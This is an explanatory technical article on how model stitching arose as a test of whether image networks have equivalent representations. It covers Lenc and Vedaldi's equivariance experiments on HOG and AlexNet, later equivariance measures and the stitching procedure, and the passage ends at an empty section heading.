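# The origins of model stitching as a test of equivalent representations in image networks

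## What would it mean for two image networks to have equivalent representations?

Model stitching is a way of comparing two trained neural networks. The experimenter feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's late layers through a small trainable layer, and measures how well the combination works. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method at the University of Oxford in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015. Two networks that recognise objects in photographs can learn from the same pictures and reach the same accuracy, but still have entirely different internal numbers. Lenc and Vedaldi wanted to find out whether such networks are really different or compute the same things in a different arrangement.

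The question was fairly new in 2014. For two decades most image recognition programs had consisted of two separate parts. The first turned the pixels into a list of numbers using a fixed recipe designed by people. A common recipe was HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which divides the image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. The second, a classifier, learned from labelled examples to turn that list into a category. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that training adjusted only the classifier, so people had to improve the recipe themselves.

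The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in recognising the contents of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the main task as assigning each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The contest's official score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among a program's five best guesses. Most of the stitching literature reports the stricter top-1 error, the share of test images whose highest-scoring category is wrong. Random guessing among 1,000 equally common categories gives a top-1 error of 99.9%.

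AlexNet, the network described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), won the 2012 classification contest with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned its features and its classifier together from raw pixels. Russakovsky and colleagues report that almost all teams were using networks of this kind by 2014. The copy of AlexNet that Lenc and Vedaldi studied has a top-1 error of 43%.

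This shift made the question of equivalence worth asking. HOG is a published formula, so two laboratories that apply it to the same photograph with the same settings get the same numbers, but a learned representation comes out different every time someone trains a network.

### Layers, channels and where to cut

AlexNet is a convolutional network, a chain of layers in which each layer takes a grid of numbers and passes on another grid. The first grid is the photograph itself, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at every position. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each of them a small block of weights. At position (i, j), filter number k takes the patch of input x_ij around that position, forms a weighted sum and adds a constant:

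z_ijk = w_k · x_ij + b_k

The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each result. AlexNet uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2015 review, calls the grid of values from one filter a feature map. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, each of which is one channel of the output. Because a filter keeps the same weights at every position, its channel measures the same feature, such as a horizontal edge, everywhere in the picture.

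In the textbook's version of AlexNet, the first layer turns a 224 × 224 pixel image into 96 channels on a 54 × 54 grid. The fifth and last convolutional layer produces 256 channels on a 12 × 12 grid. Three more layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, then turn this output into scores for the categories.

An experimenter can cut such a chain after any layer. The part before the cut is a function φ and the part after it is a function ψ, so the network's answer for an image x is ψ(φ(x)). (Lenc and Vedaldi write φ₁ and φ₂ for the two parts.) "Representation" refers both to φ and to the activations φ(x) it produces, and ψ is the predictor that uses those activations. With the cut after the fifth convolutional layer, φ(x) is a list of 256 × 12 × 12 = 36,864 numbers. HOG fits the same scheme, with the recipe as φ and the classifier as ψ, so experimenters can ask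 the same questions about handcrafted and learned features.

A 1×1 convolution is the smallest possible, with filters that cover only one position. Each output channel is a weighted sum of the input channels at that position, so the convolution mixes channels but cannot detect patterns that spread over neighbouring positions. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* describes it as a fully connected layer that acts at every pixel location with shared weights, which means the same matrix multiplies the vector of channel values at each position. *Network In Network* (2013) built image classifiers around layers that recombine feature maps in this way.

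A 1×1 convolution also has few parameters. Mapping 256 channels to 256 channels takes 65,536 weights and 256 constants. An unrestricted linear map, which can connect any of the 36,864 numbers in one representation to any of the 36,864 in another, would need about 1.36 billion weights.

### Why unit 5 does not correspond to unit 5

Training starts from random weights, which in AlexNet came from a normal distribution centered on zero, and changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training images. The error has many local minima as a function of the weights, and a different random start usually leads to a different minimum.

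Some of the resulting differences provably make no difference to what the network computes. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook, give the simplest case. Swap two units in a hidden layer, together with all the weights that lead into and out of them, and the output stays the same. The reason is visible in the formula for what a hidden layer passes on,

Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x + b_j),

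where w_j and b_j are the incoming weights and constant of unit j, σ is the nonlinear function and a_j holds the unit's outgoing weights. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter. A layer with H units therefore has H! equivalent orderings. The channels of a convolutional layer have the same freedom, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes, and for 256 channels the number of orderings has 507 digits.

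ReLU networks have a second symmetry, which comes from rescaling their units. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the network's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes both symmetries formally.

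Nothing in training favours one ordering of channels over another. Channel 5 may respond to horizontal edges in one network and to green patches in another, where channel 71 responds to horizontal edges. Comparing channel 5 in both networks therefore shows only the effect of their random initialisation. When Lenc and Vedaldi passed the channels of one network, unchanged, to the later layers of another, the top-1 error rose above 99%, close to the level of guessing.

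Two networks with equivalent representations may differ by more than the order and scale of their channels, so searching for the best pairing of channels may not be enough to match them. Training makes the channels of a layer useful jointly, and Dive into Deep Learning notes that an edge detector may be a direction in channel space, that is, a weighted combination of several channels. If one network has a horizontal-edge channel and another spreads the same information over ten channels, no pairing will match them, but a matrix that mixes channels could.

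### The definition, and why it needs a restriction

Lenc and Vedaldi's definition allows for all of these cases at once. Two representations φ and φ' are equivalent if there is a map E such that

φ'(x) ≈ E(φ(x)) for every image x.

The map E receives only the activations φ(x), not the image, so any information about the image in its output must already be present in φ(x) in some form. E must also be the same for all images.

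Taken literally, the condition only requires a map from φ to φ'. Suppose that φ' returns zeros for every photograph. A map that sends everything to zero then satisfies the condition for any φ, although nobody would call the two representations equivalent. Full equivalence also requires a map from φ' back to φ. If only the first map exists, φ covers φ', meaning that it holds at least as much information and possibly more.

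A more serious difficulty remains even with maps in both directions. Suppose that φ is invertible, meaning that one can recover the image from its activations. Then a suitable E always exists. First apply φ⁻¹ to get the image back, then apply φ' to the image:

E = φ' ∘ φ⁻¹, so that E(φ(x)) = φ'(φ⁻¹(φ(x))) = φ'(x).

The equality is exact and holds for any φ'. If φ simply returns the pixels, the recipe gives E = φ', so the raw photograph counts as covering the fifth layer of AlexNet even though E does all the recognition. The same problem arises with HOG, which Lenc and Vedaldi point out is also at least approximately invertible. For a finite collection of photographs, φ only has to give different activations to different photographs, because E can then be a look-up table.

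The existence of a map E from φ to φ' is very weak evidence that two networks are similar. It shows only that φ keeps the information needed to compute φ', which is true of many representations that have nothing else in common. Equivalence is a meaningful claim only if E is restricted, so Lenc and Vedaldi look for a map that is simple, for example linear.

Why linear? They give their reason while discussing a related property, equivariance, which concerns how a representation changes when somebody flips or rotates the image, and they then carry it over to E. Representations usually feed into something linear. HOG features go to a linear classifier, and the activations of a convolutional layer go to the next layer's filters, which form weighted sums before any nonlinear function acts. A short calculation shows what this buys. Let E multiply the channels by a matrix A and add a constant c,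 and let the next layer's filters have weights W and constants b. Then

W(Aφ(x) + c) + b = (WA)φ(x) + (Wc + b).

The right-hand side is again a set of linear filters acting on φ(x), so inserting E has the same effect as choosing different weights for the next layer and adds no nonlinear computation. In their AlexNet experiments, Lenc and Vedaldi read off the activations just before the ReLU, so the next operation is not linear. There, E merges with the preceding filters by the same algebra, and still adds no nonlinear computation.

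Linear maps can also represent the harmless differences between two training runs. A reordering of channels is a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and a rescaling is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. A general matrix can also gather a feature that one network has spread over ten channels.

If E must be linear, two networks can hold exactly the same information and still fail the test, because only a nonlinear map can connect the forms in which they hold it. Linear equivalence therefore requires more than shared information. The information in φ must also be in a form that a layer built for φ' could use after a change of weights. This is probably the better criterion for anyone interested in how networks work, rather than in what could in principle be extracted from them, but it is a choice, and it can affect whether two networks count as equivalent.

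### What transfer experiments had left open

In the same month, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) were working on a related problem. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, they studied how well features learned on one task work for another. They randomly split the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer AlexNet-type network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, randomly reinitialised the layers above and trained those upper layers on B.

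The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at the third layer and more at layers four to seven. The drop was also larger when the tasks had less in common. With seven layers copied, accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points for the random halves, but by 25 points when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

These results suggest that early layers are general and late layers are specific to their task, but they do not show whether two networks have equivalent representations. The upper layers learn from scratch on top of the copied features, so a good result shows that those features are useful for task B, but not whether they resemble the features the B network learned in its own training. In a second version of the experiment, Yosinski and colleagues also trained the copied layers, which changes the representation being studied.

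A test that retrains the upper layers can also show a loss of accuracy even when the representation is identical to the original. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied the first layers of the B network, froze them and retrained the upper layers on B, so both the features and the task were unchanged. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, most of all at layers four and five. They attributed the drop to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the first training, and retraining the upper layers alone could not recover that arrangement.

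Lenc and Vedaldi avoided both problems by keeping the two trained networks fixed and learning only the map E between them. If the two representations are identical, the identity map is a perfect solution, and any other result is evidence about how φ and φ' are related. The same approach works with a single network if φ' is that network's response to a flipped or rotated copy of the image.

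## Do a network's features change predictably when the image is flipped or rotated?

Stitching adapts a test that needs only one network. Lenc and Vedaldi looked for a simple map that turns a network's activations for a photograph into its activations for a flipped, rotated or rescaled copy. If such a map exists, the representation changes predictably when the image is transformed in that way.

### Equivariance and invariance

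Let g be a transformation of the image, such as a left-right flip, and gx the transformed image. A representation φ is equivariant with g if there is a map M_g such that

φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x) for every image x.

Each transformation g has its own map M_g, which must work for every image. Invariance is the special case where M_g is the identity, so φ(gx) ≈ φ(x). It helps with naming objects, because a mirrored cat is still a cat. But it also removes information that other tasks need. For example, a program that has to report which way the cat is facing needs features that change when the image is flipped. Equivariance allows features to change, as long as they change predictably.

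Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts by design. Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so shifting the image shifts the feature maps, apart from errors at the borders and from sampling. AlexNet's architecture does not guarantee a similar relationship for flips or rotations, so only an experiment can show whether its features change predictably under them.

If φ is invertible and M_g can be any function, M_g always exists. The same is true of the map E between two networks, so Lenc and Vedaldi look for a linear map in both cases.

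If a representation φ loses information, there may be no map from φ(x) to φ(gx), even an unrestricted one. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives the exact condition for a map to exist: whenever φ assigns the same activations to two images, it must also assign the same activations to their transformed copies. Suppose an image consists of two numbers (u, v) and φ keeps only u. If g swaps the numbers, then φ(gx) = v, which cannot be computed from u. If g doubles both, then φ(gx) = 2u, so the map is multiplication by two. Although φ loses v in both cases, the loss rules out a map only when g moves the lost information into the part that φ keeps.

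### The HOG flip, written out by hand

HOG, the handcrafted recipe that records edge strengths in each cell of an image, is a case where the map follows from the definition. Take an image with just two cells side by side, and let each cell record the strength of edges in four directions: horizontal (h), vertical (v), rising to the right (r) and falling to the right (f). The representation is then a list of eight numbers:

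φ(x) = (h₁, v₁, r₁, f₁, h₂, v₂, r₂, f₂).

A left-right flip moves the contents of the left cell to the right cell and the reverse. Inside each cell, horizontal edges stay horizontal and vertical edges stay vertical, but rising edges become falling ones. So

φ(gx) = (h₂, v₂, f₂, r₂, h₁, v₁, f₁, r₁).

The flip only rearranges the numbers, so M_g is a permutation matrix and the equality is exact. The VLFeat computer vision library's demonstration script, *vl demo hog*, does this in one line of code, which reverses the order of the cell columns and permutes the entries within each cell. The library's tutorial, *HOG features*, adds that the result matches the features of the flipped image only if the image contains a whole number of cells. Otherwise some pixels are left over at one edge, and the flip moves them to the other.

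Upside-down flips and rotations by 180° are also exact permutations. A rotation by 90° is only approximately one, because most versions of HOG sort edge directions into nine bins covering 180°. Each bin is 20° wide, so a 90° rotation shifts every edge by four and a half bins instead of a whole number.

### Learning the map from photographs

Nobody can write down M_g for AlexNet in this way, so Lenc and Vedaldi estimated it from examples. They used an affine map, M_g φ(x) = Aφ(x) + b, and chose the matrix A and the constants b to minimise

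λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(φ(gxᵢ), Aφ(xᵢ) + b).

The sum is the reconstruction error, which compares the features of each transformed image with those the map predicts from the original. R(A) is a regulariser that penalises unwanted kinds of matrices, and λ sets its weight.

They tried this on HOG first, where the right answer is known for some transformations. The map had to predict a 5 × 5 block of cells in the transformed image from a 9 × 9 block in the original. The original block was larger because a rotation can bring in material from outside the smaller one. They used 1,000 photographs to fit the map and another 1,000 to test it.

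Even for blocks this small, A has about a million entries. Plain least squares, which minimises the reconstruction error with no penalty, overfitted badly. Each row of A predicts one number of the output and has about 2,500 weights, judging by the reported sparsity figures. With 1,000 training photographs, many settings of those weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict poorly on new photographs.

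Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, did much better. It still tends to spread small weights over many inputs, whereas the HOG flip needs only one weight per row. Lenc and Vedaldi got their best results by allowing at most k non-zero entries in each row and choosing them with forward selection, which adds inputs one at a time. The best value was k = 5, which leaves 0.2% of the entries non-zero.

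The 180° rotation is a clear check because its exact solution is a permutation. Forward selection found this permutation and had zero error on the test photographs. Least squares and ridge regression did not find it, although it was a possible solution for both.

Searching all the inputs for every row is slow, so Lenc and Vedaldi added a second restriction based on geometry. A feature in the rotated image should depend only on what was near the corresponding position in the original. They therefore allowed non-zero weights only for an m × m neighbourhood of cells around that position. For a 45° rotation, the best combination was k = 5 and m = 3. With very small neighbourhoods, the three fitting methods performed almost equally well, presumably because the restriction had removed most of the surplus weights. The restriction also cut the fitting time for a 9 × 9 array with k = 5 from 281 to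 13 seconds.

Lenc and Vedaldi also tested whether the predicted features were useful for classification, which a low reconstruction error does not show by itself. They trained a linear classifier on HOG features to tell cat faces from dog faces, then rotated or rescaled the 1,000 test images by increasing amounts. Without correction, the classifier soon failed, especially under rotation. When they corrected the features with the learned map, the classifier performed almost as well as on the original images at every angle and scale they tried.

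### Moving positions, then mixing channels

In a convolutional network, M_g can be much smaller. Flips, rotations and rescalings are affine transformations, which act in the same way everywhere in the image: one step to the right in the original becomes the same step in the transformed image, wherever it starts. The rule for combining channels can therefore be the same at every position, which is what a convolution provides. Lenc and Vedaldi built a transformation layer that works in two steps:

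1. It moves the activations at each grid position (u, v) to the position g(u, v), rounded to the nearest point on the grid, and leaves the channels as they are.
2. It applies a set of linear filters, one for each channel, which recombine the channels at and around each position.

Flipping HOG features takes the same two steps: reversing the order of the cells, then swapping rising and falling edges. Both steps are necessary. If a network has one channel for rising edges and another for falling edges, reversing only the positions puts the activations in the right places but the wrong channels.

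AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels, so filters that cover 3 × 3 positions need 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights, while an unrestricted linear map on the same layer needs more than a billion. A stitching layer has the mixing step but not the moving step, because both networks receive the photograph in the same orientation.

### Should the map match the features or preserve the answer?

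The reconstruction error treats the features as the thing to get right. Lenc and Vedaldi also tried a loss that depends on what the rest of the network does with them. It starts from an image transformed by g⁻¹, the reverse of g, and uses M_g to undo the damage inside the network. If the representation is equivariant, then

M_g φ(g⁻¹x) ≈ φ(gg⁻¹x) = φ(x),

so the later layers ψ receive roughly what they would have received from the untouched photograph. Training adjusts A and b to minimise

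λR(A) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ψ(Aφ(g⁻¹xᵢ) + b)),

where yᵢ is the correct category and ℓ is now the classification loss that trained the network in the first place. The layers φ and ψ stay frozen. This is also the loss they used for stitching.

They compared the two approaches on AlexNet with photographs flipped vertically. They used the activations before the ReLU because maps between non-negative activations were harder to learn. For the first two convolutional layers, forward selection worked better, needing fewer training images and giving a smaller reconstruction error with about the same classification error. The best setting was k = 25 and m = 3, so each AlexNet feature needed more inputs than a HOG feature did.

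From the third convolutional layer (Conv3) on, the map trained on the classification loss had a much lower classification error than the map trained to match features, even though the feature-matching map had a clearly smaller reconstruction error.

Squared error gives deviations of the same size the same weight, even when they affect a trained classifier's output differently. Suppose the correct activations are (1, 10) and the later layers use only the first number. A map that outputs (0, 10) has a squared error of only 1, but it gets the number those layers use wrong. A map that outputs (1, 5) has a squared error of 25, but the classifier's answer doesn't change.

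Sun found a more extreme case when predicting how a network's features change as an object's hue rotates around the colour wheel. A random orthogonal map, which preserves lengths and angles, could score higher on a geometric measure than a correctly fitted map, but it wrecked the network's later behaviour. Geometric closeness is therefore poor evidence unless someone also checks how the network behaves with the mapped features.

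The classification loss has the opposite weakness. It rewards any map that leads to the right category, even if its output looks unlike anything the network produces for a real photograph. A low error shows that the later layers can use the corrected features, but not that those features equal φ(x). In AlexNet, the maps trained with this loss were the worse match from Conv3 onward. The same choice between direct matching and task loss matching came up again in the stitching papers of 2021.

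### What happened in AlexNet

Lenc and Vedaldi then used the classification loss to test four transformations at each of the five convolutional layers. The table gives top-1 error on transformed ImageNet validation photographs, first with no correction and then with a learned map after the named layer. The intact network has an error of 43% on untransformed photographs.

| Map inserted after | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | Rescaling | 90° rotation |
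|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Conv2 | 45% | 46% | 48% | 46% |
| Conv3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Conv4 | 44% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
| Conv5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

Turning the photographs upside down raises the error from 43% to 75%. A linear map after Conv1 removes all of the increase, and one after Conv5 removes three quarters of it. Rotation by 90° follows the same pattern. So a linear map can largely undo a transformation that was rare in training, even at the deepest convolutional layer. In another experiment, with rotations from 0° to 90°, intermediate angles were slightly harder to correct, and Lenc and Vedaldi suggest that better handling of interpolation and image borders would help.

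The maps work less well in deeper layers. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to those layers being more specialised, which may make it impossible to transform their features perfectly for image changes not seen in training. Sun's condition suggests a possible reason. If a deep layer assigns nearly the same activations to two upright objects but different ones to the same objects upside down, no map can turn the first set into the second. The AlexNet experiment did not test this explanation, and a nonlinear or better-trained map might reduce the decline. Sun also tested colour changes and blurring on four pretrained networks and found them harder to carry out on the features of deeper layers.

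Left-right flips need little correction because they raise the error by only one point, and Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that AlexNet has learned to be invariant to them. They also say that learning a map for rescaling is no better than leaving the features unchanged, but their table does not support this well. Rescaling by 2^(−1/2) along each side, which halves the area, raises the error to 61%, and the learned maps reduce it to between 45% and 50%. They may be referring only to the step that mixes channels, which would add little if moving the activations to their new positions already removes most of the added error. The table has no row for moving without mixing, so this explanation cannot be checked against it.

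Their count of invariant channels gives some support to this reading, because it is based only on the mixing filters. They scored each channel by comparing the size of its row of weights with and without the weight that connects the channel to itself, so a channel that depends mostly on itself scores high. They then replaced the highest-scoring rows with rows that only rescale the channel, and counted how many they could replace before classification performance fell by more than 5% relative to the full map.

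In Conv5, 255 of the 256 channels (99.6%) were invariant to left-right flips by this measure, and 252 (98.4%) were invariant to rescaling. Only 47 (18.4%) were invariant to upside-down flips, and 56 (21.9%) to 90° rotations. These numbers fit what a network can learn from ordinary photographs, which show objects facing left or right and at many sizes but rarely upside down.

Invariance did not increase steadily with depth. The share of channels invariant to left-right flips was 54% in Conv1, 51% in Conv2, 62% in Conv3 and 89% in Conv4. For upside-down flips, the share was highest in Conv1, at 55%. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that pooling, which summarises small neighbourhoods between layers, can undo the invariance of the channels before it.

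"Invariant" also has a weaker meaning here than in the definition. An invariant channel detects the same thing in the original and flipped photographs, but its feature map is flipped along with the photograph because the transformation layer still moves the activations. By the strict definition, most of these channels are equivariant, with a transformation that only changes the positions of their activations.

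The learned maps also made it faster to estimate how far a cat's face is tilted. A program can rotate the image to every candidate angle and compute the features each time, or it can compute them once and apply a stored M_g for each angle. The second method was up to 22 times faster. Its average error was higher than the first method's with HOG features (17.0° against 14.9°) but lower with Conv3 features (11.6° against 13.3°).

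### How researchers measure learned equivariance now

Later researchers mostly wanted to compare many networks, and fitting a map M_g for every layer and transformation is laborious. Their measures either restrict M_g much further, assume it in advance, or don't use it.

One restriction is to match single channels. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, described symmetries among the features of convolutional networks, which they found by studying the features and the connections between them by hand. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, automated the search. For each channel c they compute

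max over c′ of corr(φ(gx)_c, gφ(x)_c′),

where gφ(x)_c′ is the feature map of channel c′ after the same flip, shift or rotation as the image. In terms of the transformation layer, they keep the moving step and reduce the mixing step to picking the one best channel. Setting c′ = c gives a score for invariance. They use Pearson correlation because cosine similarity, the usual choice until then, rises with the average size of the activations, which differs between layers.

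In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the early and middle layers scored much higher for rotation equivariance than for invariance. The network had learned rotated copies of the same feature in different channels, much as HOG has separate entries for rising and falling edges. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) reports a similar result for flips in a VGG11 network trained with a loss that rewards equal outputs for an image and its mirror image. Mirroring the filters in the network's second layer gave nearly the same filters in a different order.

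Matching channels one at a time misses features that a network spreads across several channels. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes a method without this limit. The method learns a short list of active features from the activations for one image and uses it to predict the activations for 32 versions of the image made by rotating and reflecting it.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) assume the map in advance. Their method rotates the image by a tiny angle t, runs the network, rotates any image-like output back by t, and measures how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero. For an equivariant network, this rate is zero. They also split the rate into contributions from each layer and found evidence that aliasing was a main source of error. Aliasing happens when a grid is too coarse for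 fine detail and turns it into false coarse detail, which then moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

Gruver and colleagues compared the final outputs of 410 image classifiers and found that more accurate models were more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Bruintjes and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more equivariant than transformers in the early and middle layers. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the network.

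*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) also found that the difference shrinks with depth. Its equivariance score fell from 0.94 to 0.51 through the layers of ResNet-101, a convolutional network, while a transformer started at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47. The score is computed by finding weighted combinations of grid positions that correlate strongly between the original and the transformed image, which requires neither a fitted M_g nor knowledge of the transformation. A separate invariance score measures whether the matching combinations use the same weights. Lin and colleagues include it because they object that the 2015 test treats invariance as a property of single channels and not of the whole representation.

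Training on transformed images generally raises these scores. When Lin and colleagues added small rotations, shifts and changes of scale to a ResNet-18's training images, equivariance in the deeper layers rose from about 0.45 to 0.62, and invariance in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41.

In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) tested several of these measures on networks that are equivariant by construction. The Lie derivative ranked an exactly rotation-equivariant network last and an untrained one first. This measure assumes how the output should rotate, and the untrained network's output barely changed with its input. The SEIS score dropped when a rotation mixed channels as well as moving features to new positions.

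Their own measure uses CKA, a similarity index from 0 to 1 that compares the similarities between images in one set of activations with those between the same images in another. They apply it directly to the activations for the original and transformed images, without a map. If M_g preserves lengths and angles, exact equivariance gives a CKA of 1, so a lower value rules it out. A value of 1 does not prove equivariance, and CKA is largely insensitive to the damage from aliasing.

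Schlesinger and colleagues also show that a linear map can fail to capture a predictable change in features. They took features that are exactly equivariant and added the squares of some combinations of them. The new features still completely determine their transformed versions, but no matrix can convert the new features into those versions. A fitted affine map left an error of about 0.7, on a scale where a perfect fit gives 0 and randomly paired images give about 1.

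## How does a stitching layer join two trained networks?

Lenc and Vedaldi tested for equivalence by making the map E part of a working network, which they named a "Franken-CNN" (CNN is short for convolutional neural network). Later papers call it a stitched network, and E its stitching layer. *Model Stitching* (2023) calls the network that supplies the early layers the "sender" and the one that supplies the late layers the "receiver".

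### The procedure

Let the sender be ψ∘φ, which means that φ acts first and ψ second, and let the receiver be ψ'∘φ'. The experiment has six steps:

1. Choose a layer in each trained network and cut the network after it.
2. Freeze all the weights of both networks.
3. Set ψ and φ' aside, and connect φ to ψ' through a new layer E. The stitched network's answer for an image x is ψ'(E(φ(x))).
4. Train only E, on images labelled for the receiver's task, to reduce the classification loss of the stitched network.
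5. Measure the stitched network's error on images that played no part in the training.
6. Compare this error with that of the intact receiver on the same images.

Training looks for the E that minimises

λR(E) + (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, ψ'(E(φ(xᵢ)))),

with the labels yᵢ, the classification loss ℓ and the penalty R as in the equivariance test. Lenc and Vedaldi trained E on ImageNet's training images and measured the error on its validation images.

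E learns by gradient descent, like any other layer. For each image, the program runs the stitched network forwards and computes the loss. It then works backwards through ψ' to find δₖ, the rate at which the loss changes with the k-th number that E puts out. If E multiplies its input by a matrix A, the loss changes with the weight Aₖₗ at the rate

δₖ · φ(x)ₗ,

and training moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The receiver's late layers never change, but they determine every δₖ and so decide which outputs of E matter. The backward calculation stops at E, so the sender only has to run forwards.

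Stitching freezes the upper layers, ψ', whereas Yosinski and colleagues retrained them in their transfer experiments. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives an example in which retraining the late layers failed to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

### From a transformed image to a second network

The procedure takes most of its parts from the equivariance test, in which a map M_g corrects the features of a transformed image. The two tests minimise nearly the same loss:

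- equivariance: ℓ(y, ψ(M_g φ(g⁻¹x)))
- stitching: ℓ(y, ψ'(E φ(x)))

In both the equivariance test and stitching, a linear map has to convert unfamiliar features into something the late layers can use. The features are unfamiliar in the equivariance test because the photograph has been flipped or rotated, and in stitching because they come from another network, though the photograph is unchanged. Both methods can instead fit the map by matching features directly, with φ'(x) replacing φ(gx) as the target in stitching.

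The stitching layer E does not need to move activations to new positions, because both networks receive the photograph in the same orientation. If the two networks' feature maps differ in size, the experimenter has to resize the sender's maps before they enter the receiver.

There are several ways to resize a grid. *Model Stitching* enlarges one by copying each value into a block of equal values, so a row containing 2 and 6 becomes 2, 2, 6, 6. In his doctoral thesis, *Representation of spatial transformations in deep neural networks*, Lenc (2018) enlarged grids with bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with intermediate values. To shrink them, he kept the nearest existing value, which discards three quarters of the positions when each side is halved. A poor result after heavy shrinking may therefore be partly due to the resizing and not to any difference between the networks' features.

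### A two-number example

Suppose that each image contains just two quantities, a and b, and that the task is to compute a − b. The sender stores them as they are and subtracts:

φ(x) = (a, b), ψ(a, b) = a − b.

The receiver stores them in the opposite order and doubles b, and its late part allows for this:

φ'(x) = (2b, a), ψ'(u, v) = v − u/2.

For an image with a = 3 and b = 1, the sender's features are (3, 1) and its answer is 3 − 1 = 2. The receiver's features are (2, 3) and its answer is 3 − 2/2 = 2. The networks give the same answer for this image and every other, although their features look different.

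Without a stitching layer, ψ' receives (3, 1) and treats the 3 as a doubled b and the 1 as a. Its answer is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. The map

E(a, b) = (2b, a)

corrects both the order and the scale. It turns (3, 1) into (2, 3), and the answer is 2 again. As a matrix, E has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), so it is a reordering combined with a rescaling. These are the two differences between training runs that leave a ReLU network's function unchanged.

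Stitching fails when the sender discards information that the task requires. For example, if φ kept only the sum a + b, the images (3, 1) and (2, 2) would both give 4, but the correct answers are 2 and 0. No map E, linear or otherwise, could produce both answers from the same input.

In a real network, nobody knows E in advance, so it has to be learned from examples. Training may instead find a different map that gives the right answers, such as (a, b) → (0, a − b), whose output does not match the receiver's features.

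### Why the stitching layer is a convolution

In the toy example, E has four weights. For a real layer, the number of weights depends on which connections the experimenter allows. The fifth convolutional layer of the original AlexNet has 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid (12 × 12 in the textbook's version), so it outputs 43,264 numbers per image. The table gives the number of weights needed to map this layer onto another of the same size, not counting the added constants.

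| Which inputs each output may use | Weights |
|---|---|
| All channels at all positions | 1,871,773,696 |
| All channels at the same position, with a separate matrix for each position | 11,075,584 |
| All channels in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, with the same weights everywhere | 589,824 |
| All channels at the same position, with the same weights everywhere (1×1 convolution) | 65,536 |

The first map has 43,264² weights, which is more than a thousand for each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. At four bytes each, they take up about 7.5 gigabytes. Restricting each output to inputs from its own position divides the number of weights by 169, the number of positions. Sharing one matrix between all positions divides it by 169 again. Sharing also provides more data for fitting each weight, because every photograph contributes 169 positions to the weight's gradient.

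The size of E also affects how to interpret a good result. An unrestricted linear map, trained on labelled photographs, could combine evidence from distant parts of the picture and do some of the recognition itself, which a 1×1 convolution cannot do because it works on one position at a time.

Bansal and colleagues' rule for choosing a stitching layer is that the stitched network should still have the receiver's type of architecture. A 1×1 convolution fits this rule well because it can merge with the sender's last filters without making them larger. A 3×3 stitching layer would turn a preceding layer of 3×3 filters into one of 5×5 filters, which cover a larger area than any single layer at that depth of AlexNet. For transformers, Bansal and colleagues apply the same linear map to every patch.

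The original stitching layers were not necessarily 1×1 convolutions. The 2015 paper describes the stitching layer only as "a bank of linear filters". It gives the size of the transformation layer's filters as m × m × D, where m is the width of the neighbourhood and D is the number of channels, but does not specify whether m was 1 for stitching. Lenc's thesis uses the same phrase for the stitching layer and does not give a size either.

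Later papers are more definite about the filter width. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) credits Lenc and Vedaldi with the idea of 1×1 stitching layers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also defines the stitching layer as a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map at every position after any resizing. A width of 1 is a natural reading of the original description, since stitching does not involve moving features between positions. But if the first experiments used wider filters, their stitching layers had more freedom than modern ones, and their error rates are not strictly comparable with later results.

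### Training the layer

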